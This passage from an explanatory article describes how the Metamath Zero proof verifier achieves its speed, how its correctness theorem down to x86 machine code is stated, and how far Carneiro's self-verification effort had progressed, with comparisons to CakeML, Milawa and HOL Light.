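3. UHyp takes ⊢ a → (b → a) off the stack, and UTerm im confirms that it is an implication and splits it into its two sides.
4. URef 0 confirms that the left side is a, and URef 1 confirms that the right side is b → a.

The verifier never carries out the substitution itself. It takes the result from the proof file and checks it part by part.

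After step 16, the verifier runs the unify stream of a1i on what the proof has produced. That stream is UTerm im, URef 1, URef 0, UHyp, URef 0, which describes b → a with the hypothesis a. This confirms that the proof establishes the same statement that later proofs will use.

Definitions also appear in two forms, as a unify stream and as instructions that build the expression. *The MMB file format* explains that a unify stream could describe an expression that contains itself, whereas the instructions can only combine parts that already exist. Comparing the two forms therefore rules out circular definitions.

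### Equality is a comparison of addresses

URef checks whether two formulas have the same address in the store instead of comparing them symbol by symbol, so the check takes the same time for e₃₀ as for a single letter. In the example, the right side of a → (b → a) and the substitution for letter 1 have the same address because the proof built b → a once, at step 8, and reused it.

If the proof had built b → a a second time, the copy would have had a different address and the verifier would have rejected a valid proof. Such errors don't affect soundness, because expressions at the same address are always equal. The compiler has to make sure that the proof builds each expression only once.

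The scheme works because the verifier creates expressions only when the file contains an instruction to do so. Metamath checkers often build a new string for every substitution. Bruder (2025), in *Question about verifier speed*, asked Metamath's users why a new checker took about 30 seconds on set.mm. Carneiro replied that this was not unusual without careful memory management, and mentioned the overhead of creating many small strings. Bruder answered that the checker created a string only for each substitution result, which seemed unavoidable. MM0 can avoid this because a later step can point to an expression that already exists.

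The verifier handles definitions in a similar way. When two statements differ only by unfolded definitions, the proof pushes the claim that they are equal onto the stack and breaks it into smaller claims. The proof can split two expressions with the same constructor into their parts, or replace a definition with its body. The verifier removes a claim once both sides have the same address. These proofs are short because they mostly take apart expressions they have already built.

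### How the cost grows

Checking time is almost proportional to the length of the proof, but the verifier also has to reread a theorem's statement every time the proof applies the theorem. Checking a proof of length n whose longest cited statement has length m therefore takes O(mn) time, meaning that the time grows no faster than m times n.

Checking time becomes quadratic only when one statement is about as long as the whole file. Carneiro's example is a theorem T about a number a, which states that a · N = 0, where N is the number n written as n nested applications of "the successor of", starting from 0. (The statement is false for most a, but an axiom could assert it, and only its length matters here.) A proof then applies T to each number from 0 to n and discards the results. Because of sharing, the file's length is only proportional to n. But the verifier must read all n layers of N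 each time it applies T, so it reads about n² layers in total. With n = 10,000, tens of thousands of instructions would lead to about 100 million comparisons.

In practice, very long statements are rare, and a proof seldom cites one repeatedly. A hostile entrant in the Fermat competition could still write a file that does this to waste the organiser's time, but it would not get a false proof accepted.

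The verifier also uses little memory. Carneiro reports a peak below one megabyte on set.mm, even though the library includes some theorems written as stress tests. The C verifier has fixed memory limits, including 64 megabytes for the store, and rejects any proof that exceeds them. Fixed limits keep the program simple, and a user with a larger proof can recompile it with higher ones. The file format also limits each individual proof to four gigabytes.

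### The measurements

The main speed test in the 2019 preprint used a translation of set.mm with over 34,000 proofs. Carneiro compared the verifier with metamath.exe, Metamath's reference checker, and with smm, the fastest Metamath checker, which O'Rear (2016) announced in *Yet another new proof verifier*. An earlier version of Carneiro's verifier took 500 milliseconds on about 30,000 proofs, according to the slides of a 2019 talk, *x86 verification from scratch*.

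Metamath's own checkers have changed since then. Bartlett (2025), in *metamath-docker and profiling checkmm.cpp*, timed six of them on a newer copy of set.mm. The fastest was metamath-knife, a later version of smm.

| Checker | Source | Conditions | Time for set.mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM0 verifier | Carneiro | Intel i7 at 3.9 GHz, one thread | 195 ± 5 ms |
| smm | Carneiro | Same processor, one thread | 927 ± 28 ms |
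| metamath.exe | Carneiro | Processor not given | About 8 s |
| metamath-knife | Bartlett | Docker container, October 2025 | 575 ± 5 ms |
| metamath.exe | Bartlett | Docker container, October 2025 | 3.31 ± 0.05 s |

On the same processor, MM0 was nearly five times as fast as smm. Bartlett didn't test MM0, so metamath-knife's 575 milliseconds and MM0's 195 come from different machines and different versions of the library. Both can be roughly compared with the reference checker. Metamath-knife took about a sixth of the reference checker's time in 2025, and MM0 took about a fortieth in 2019, which suggests that MM0 is still well ahead.

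Carneiro calls his comparison with the Metamath checkers unfair, though he adds that "in a sense that's the point". The programs don't read the same data, because the translation adds a lot of information to set.mm and rearranges it to be quick to check. He planned to try larger and less carefully optimised libraries, but in his 2022 thesis he still gave the 2019 timing and described those tests as future work.

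The preprint also mentions that Isabelle, Coq and Lean take over an hour to compile their standard libraries, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as MM0 takes on set.mm. Carneiro calls this comparison unfair too. The libraries differ, and those builds include much of the work of turning a human's proof script into a complete proof, which MM0 does before the verifier starts.

Carneiro timed the Peano Arithmetic library when it had about 1,000 theorems. Compiling the proof file from MM1 took 306 milliseconds and checking it took 2, less than 1% of the total. Anyone who receives a finished proof can skip compilation and only run the verifier. Compilation was also fast enough to be useful to the author, because MM1 reported errors within half a second of an edit throughout the library's development.

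### Other verifiers, and a new use in teaching

One verifier by other people, *The Trivial Metamath Zero kernel*, was made for an experimental project called Trivial and also lets users inspect its state for debugging. *The MMB file format* warns anyone writing a verifier that the format is not yet stable.

The best-documented example comes from Carnap, a website where students write logic proofs and get feedback on every line. Leach-Krouse (2026), in *Carnap Ten Years Later*, reports that it has served over 45,000 students and supports more than fifty formal systems. Its original checker searches for ways to match a student's line to a rule, and this search caused bugs and slowed the checker down. Adding a new logic required changing the program. The checker runs in the student's browser, and the server records the result without checking the proof again.

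Leach-Krouse's redesign splits the work as MM0 does. A proof compiler called abc turns a student's text into an MM0 proof file, and a verifier called mm0-zig checks the file. Abc can fill in parts that the student leaves out, such as the assumptions in force on each line, so the searching happens in a program that nobody has to trust. Leach-Krouse chose MM0 less for its speed than for its small verifier, which one person can understand and audit. Another reason was that a new logic can be added without changing the verifier, using only a file of sorts, symbols and axioms, plus some annotations for abc where necessary.

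Mm0-zig has about 4,500 lines of code, compared with 730 lines of C for Carneiro's early verifier in the 2019 slides. It follows the design of mm0-c closely and may share its mistakes, so it provides a weaker second check on a proof than a verifier written from scratch would. It is nearly as fast as mm0-c, averaging 7.1 milliseconds to mm0-c's 6.1 on the Peano library, which had grown to 2,723 axioms and theorems. Leach-Krouse repeats Carneiro's claim to the speed record for set.mm, but did not time set.mm again.

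Both abc and mm0-zig work and can run in a browser, and a web editor checks proofs as the user types. The new server and the graphical exercises are unfinished. Until they are ready, users have to write proofs as plain text, which Leach-Krouse considers too much to ask of students in a first logic course.

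## How is the verifier to be proved correct down to its machine code, and how much is done?

Carneiro has written down the theorem that the verifier must satisfy, but as of July 2026 he had not finished proving it. The theorem requires that the verifier always halt when Linux loads it and runs it on any specification file. If the verifier exits with code 0, which means success, the file must be a well-formed MM0 specification whose theorems are all provable from its axioms. Any other exit code means failure.

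In the preprint, Carneiro gives the formal version as two short statements:

- initialConfig VerifierElf k → alwaysTerminates k s 0
- initialConfig VerifierElf k ∧ succeeds k s 0 → Valid s

VerifierElf is the program file, k is the state of the machine just after Linux has loaded it, and s is the text of the specification. The 0 stands for empty output, since the verifier prints nothing and signals success or failure only through its exit code. Valid s means that s parses as a well-formed MM0 file and all its theorems have proofs.

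In these statements, Carneiro declares the program as an abstract definition, like the blank "and" in the earlier example, without giving its bytes. The theorem therefore amounts to a claim that such a program exists, and the proof file has to supply the bytes.

### What the theorem leaves out

A program that always fails also satisfies both statements. It halts, and because it never reports success, the second statement holds trivially. Ruling this out would be unrealistic, because any program can fail for reasons outside its control, such as Linux refusing it memory. The theorem is useful only when somebody runs the verifier and sees it succeed. To complete the bootstrap, the verifier must succeed on the specification file that contains these two statements.

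The theorem doesn't mention the proof file either. The verifier reads the specification from standard input and opens the proof file separately. In Carneiro's model, reading any file other than standard input can return any bytes. The theorem therefore has to hold for every possible proof file, including one from a hostile entrant in the Fermat competition. Carneiro could also redesign the proof format without changing the theorem.

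The theorem doesn't imply that the axioms are consistent, so a correct verifier may still accept 0 = 1 from contradictory ones.

Carneiro's thesis answers a common objection, that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes a self-verifying prover pointless. He replies that the limitation is technical and that a suitably modified statement avoids it. By Gödel's theorem, Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from its own axioms. The verifier's theorem is much weaker. It is only that if the verifier accepts 0 = 1 as a theorem of Peano Arithmetic, then a proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms exists. This concerns whether a program follows certain rules, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Peano Arithmetic from proving it. Such a proof would not show that the axioms are consistent, so confidence in them has to come from somewhere else.

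### Describing MM0 and the processor in arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic deals only with natural numbers, so Carneiro encodes files, formulas and machine states as numbers. His formal definition of MM0 starts from the bytes of a specification file and covers parsing as well as the rules of proof. If the definition left out parsing, a verifier could satisfy the correctness theorem and still misread the file, checking a different statement from the one a human sees.

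The machine's state in the x86 model consists of the address of the next instruction, sixteen 64-bit registers, a few status flags, and the memory with its read, write and execute permissions. In one step, the machine reads the bytes at the current address, decodes them into an instruction, moves the address forward and carries out the instruction. To model system calls, Carneiro adds a record of the program's input and output to the state. He also models how Linux loads an executable file, but only for the simplest version of the ELF format.

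A human must read all of this. In the x86 paper, Carneiro counts 1,643 lines, with 311 for the arithmetic, 1,095 for the instructions, and 237 for loading and system calls. The definition of MM0 itself is additional. He adapted the model from a compact hand-written one in Sail, a language for describing processors. A fuller x86 specification existed, but it was spread across several thousand files.

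By 2022 the x86 model covered about 89 instructions, which reduce to about 25 cases. An Intel software library lists 1,503 classes of instruction, so most of x86 is missing. The omissions are safe because the model has no next state for an instruction it doesn't include. A program that reaches one is stuck, and the theorem requires that the program can always go on to exit. Nobody can therefore prove the theorem for a program that might execute a missing instruction or access forbidden memory.

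An omission from the processor model can only make a correct program impossible to prove correct. A mistake in one of the model's 89 instructions is more serious, because Carneiro could then prove a theorem that is false for a real processor. Where Intel's manual leaves a result unspecified, the model allows several next states, and the proof has to cover all of them.

In the model, each byte sequence must also decode in only one way. To show this, Carneiro's proof sorts the 46 instruction formats by one bit at a time, as a processor does. If a bit is always 0 in one group of formats and always 1 in another, no byte sequence can belong to both. This avoids comparing every format with every other, which would mean 46² = 2,116 cases.

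The thesis has a slightly weaker condition on halting for any program from Carneiro's compiler: from every state the program can reach, some path leads to an exit. A machine that could either stay where it is or exit at each step would meet this condition but might never exit. If each step of a program has only one possible result, the condition guarantees halting. The gap matters little to someone who has just watched the verifier finish.

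### Metamath C

Proving facts about x86 code by hand would take a lot of work, so Carneiro designed a programming language, Metamath C (MMC). The programmer writes a specification, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. The compiler is meant to output an executable and an MM0 proof about its bytes.

The specification is part of the types. One of Carneiro's examples is a function that adds two 32-bit numbers, x and y, and also takes as an argument a proof that x + y is less than 2³². Its return type is `sn(x + y)`, whose only member is x + y, so code that returned anything else would not compile. A programmer who has no proof that the sum fits can use `assert`, which tests the condition while the program runs and crashes the program if it is false. A crash counts as a failure, so the correctness theorem still holds.

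The return type of the main function determines the final theorem. In his defence slides, Carneiro jokingly gives this function the return type `collatz_conjecture`, named after a famous problem in number theory, and a body that always crashes. The program is correct because correctness only requires the conjecture to be true if the program succeeds, which it never does. The verifier that always fails is correct for the same reason.

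In MMC, the proof h is a ghost variable. The programmer can use it like any other variable, but the compiler generates no code for it, and it takes up no space in the finished program. Ghost variables can also hold quantities used only in the correctness proof, such as a number that shrinks on every pass through a loop and so shows that the loop ends.

The compiler works in stages:

1. It checks the types and the embedded proofs, and reports any errors to the programmer.
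2. It translates the program into the mid-level representation (MIR), a set of short blocks of code connected by jumps. MIR is the lowest level that still contains all of the programmer's proof information.
3. It marks ghost variables and replaces calculations that a processor can't perform.
4. It translates MIR into x86-like instructions that use an unlimited supply of imaginary registers. A program called a register allocator then assigns these to real registers, or to memory when the registers run out.
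5. It converts the instructions into bytes and adds the header that Linux needs to load the file.
6. It builds the proof about those bytes.

The thesis illustrates stage 3 with the sum x + y + y, where x and y are 64-bit numbers. Arithmetic in MMC is exact, so the sum z can be too large for a 64-bit register. The program returns only the last 64 bits of z, which is the remainder after dividing z by 2⁶⁴. The compiler works backwards from this result and replaces the exact sum with two additions that each discard any overflow:

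(x +₆₄ y) +₆₄ y

The answer is the same whether the overflow is discarded after each addition or only at the end. With 8-bit numbers, for example, 200 + 100 + 100 = 400, which leaves 144 after subtracting 256. Discarding the overflow early turns 200 + 100 = 300 into 44, and 44 + 100 is also 144. The compiler keeps z as a ghost variable, so the proof can still refer to the exact sum. Each +₆₄ becomes an ordinary ADD instruction.

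### A proof for each program

Other projects have proved the compiler itself correct. CompCert compiles C, and CakeML compiles a subset of Standard ML. Each has a proof that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it compiles. CompCert's proof, written in Coq, goes down to assembly language, while CakeML's, written in HOL4, goes down to machine code. Users must still prove separately that their source program does what it should.

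The MMC compiler is designed to produce a new proof each time it compiles a program, showing that the program's bytes meet its specification. Carneiro has not proved the compiler itself correct and doesn't plan to. A compiler bug may result in no proof or in one that the MM0 verifier rejects, but it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

This is useful for register allocation, because Carneiro notes that the algorithms are notoriously hard to prove correct while their results are easy to check. MMC uses an external library to allocate registers, and nobody has to trust it. Suppose the allocator puts y in the register that holds x, although the program still needs x. The compiler's proof generator tracks the contents of every register, so its record for that register changes from x to y. When a later instruction needs x, the record doesn't match and the proof can't be completed.

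This approach also means Carneiro doesn't have to define every edge case of the source language, which he considers one of the hardest parts of verifying a compiler. The drawbacks are that a program can compile without producing a proof, and that each program needs its own long proof.

The proof for a program has two parts. The first shows that the bytes decode to the intended instructions, for example that the byte c3 decodes to a return from a function. The second shows that those instructions do what the MIR version of the program requires.

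For the second half, Carneiro plans to use statements of the form {P} A {Q}, which mean that if P is true before the instructions A run, Q is true afterwards. The argument works backwards from the end of the program. A correct exit is safe, and an instruction that leads to a safe state is also safe, which extends the argument back to the first instruction. In a loop this reasoning would be circular, so the proof uses induction on a number that gets smaller with each pass.

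Pointers also complicate the proof, because a write to address a is sure to preserve a fact about the contents of address b only if a and b are different. A program with many pointers would need a proof that the addresses differ for every pair. MMC uses separation logic, in which each statement describes its own part of the machine's memory and registers, so writing to one part cannot affect a statement about another.

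### How much of the proof exists

In the March 2020 version of the preprint, the MMC compiler was only a plan. Carneiro had proved the Peano Arithmetic library, but MM0 and x86 existed only as specifications. By his thesis defence in June 2022, he had built much more:

| Part | March 2020 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the correctness theorem | Written | Written |
| Formal definitions of MM0 and x86 | Specifications only | Specifications and proof files |
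| Compiler that produces executables | Planned | Mostly working |
| Proof that the bytes decode to the right instructions | Planned | Generator complete |
| Proof that the instructions meet the MIR specification | Planned | Generator incomplete |
| Verifier written in MMC | Planned | Early drafts, waiting for the compiler |
| Final correctness proof | Missing | Missing |

The incomplete generator is the main obstacle. Without it, the compiler can show which instructions a file contains but not that they do what the programmer specified. Carneiro calls this second task the much larger part of the proof, and he warns in his chapter on it that he had not fully worked out every aspect. The language also didn't support recursive functions or requests for extra memory while a program runs.

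As of July 2026, Carneiro's project page still says that `verifier.mm1`, the file for the final proof, will "eventually" prove the theorem stated in `verifier.mm0`.

Carneiro has since taken up a similar problem for Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) presents a proof checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check all of mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official checker. He was still working on the project in January 2026, when he gave a keynote about it, also titled *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2026). His speaker biography describes MM0 as a language that "can verify" the machine code of its own checker. The phrase refers to the language's purpose, since the project page still listed the proof as unfinished six months later.

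### How other self-verifying provers compare

In 2022 Carneiro considered CakeML the most active project of this kind, and it was well ahead of MM0 because it had a finished proof down to machine code. CakeML was verified in HOL4, which is written in ML, so if CakeML could compile HOL4, it would be compiling the prover used to verify it. But HOL4 uses features of ML that CakeML lacks, so the CakeML team wrote a simpler prover, Candle, which CakeML can compile. Candle uses a variant of HOL Light's logic and can't handle many of the techniques in CakeML's own correctness proof, so HOL4 could be used to verify Candle, but Candle couldn't check the HOL4 proof.

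Jared Davis developed Milawa, a series of increasingly powerful verifiers, for a 2009 doctoral thesis. The first is simple enough to inspect and proves the second correct, which proves the next, and after about a dozen more steps the latest verifier is practical enough to prove the first one correct. The original version relied on an unverified system for running Lisp programs. Davis and Magnus Myreen later replaced that system with Jitawa, which was verified in HOL4, so Milawa also depends on a HOL4 proof.

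The earliest example that Carneiro knows of a prover verifying its own implementation is John Harrison's 2006 work on HOL Light. Harrison proved that the logic is sound relative to a model in set theory, which goes further than MM0's theorem that the verifier follows the rules. His proof doesn't cover OCaml, and he pointed out that an OCaml program could break HOL Light's soundness by altering text strings in memory. *Coq Coq Correct!*, a 2019 project, verified a checker for most of Coq's logic, but the checker was too slow to check its own proof.

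Carneiro expects MM0 to do best on speed. CakeML's compiler proof took about 14 hours to run, and he forecast that the MM0 tools would be three to five orders of magnitude faster, taking between about half a second and 50 seconds. Checking a finished proof, without generating it, would take between 5 milliseconds and half a second. He made this forecast in 2020 and repeated it in 2022, each time noting that he had no reliable figures. The forecast is still untested because the proof is unfinished.

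### What a user would still have to trust

A finished proof would remove the need to trust the compiler, but the processor and Linux would still have to behave as the model describes. The model itself could also be wrong. Carneiro has versions of it in Sail, Lean and MM0, but he derived the last two from the Sail version, so all three may contain the same mistake.

The axioms go slightly beyond textbook Peano Arithmetic. Carneiro added a sort for sets, so that proofs can refer to infinite sets of numbers, and sorts for hexadecimal digits, characters and text strings. Numbers could encode the last three, but keeping them separate lets a verifier work out the exact bytes that a definition stands for. He argues that these additions don't make any new statements about numbers provable, but left the formal proof for future work.

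A user also needs to know that the program on the computer is the one in the theorem. Carneiro designed an experimental command for this, which makes the verifier print the bytes named in a proved theorem so that the user can save them as an executable file and run it. The first time, the user must print the bytes with a verifier they already trust.

Finally, the user has to understand the theorem. Someone who took "Valid" to mean "true" would think the verifier guarantees that the axioms are true, which Carneiro never set out to prove.
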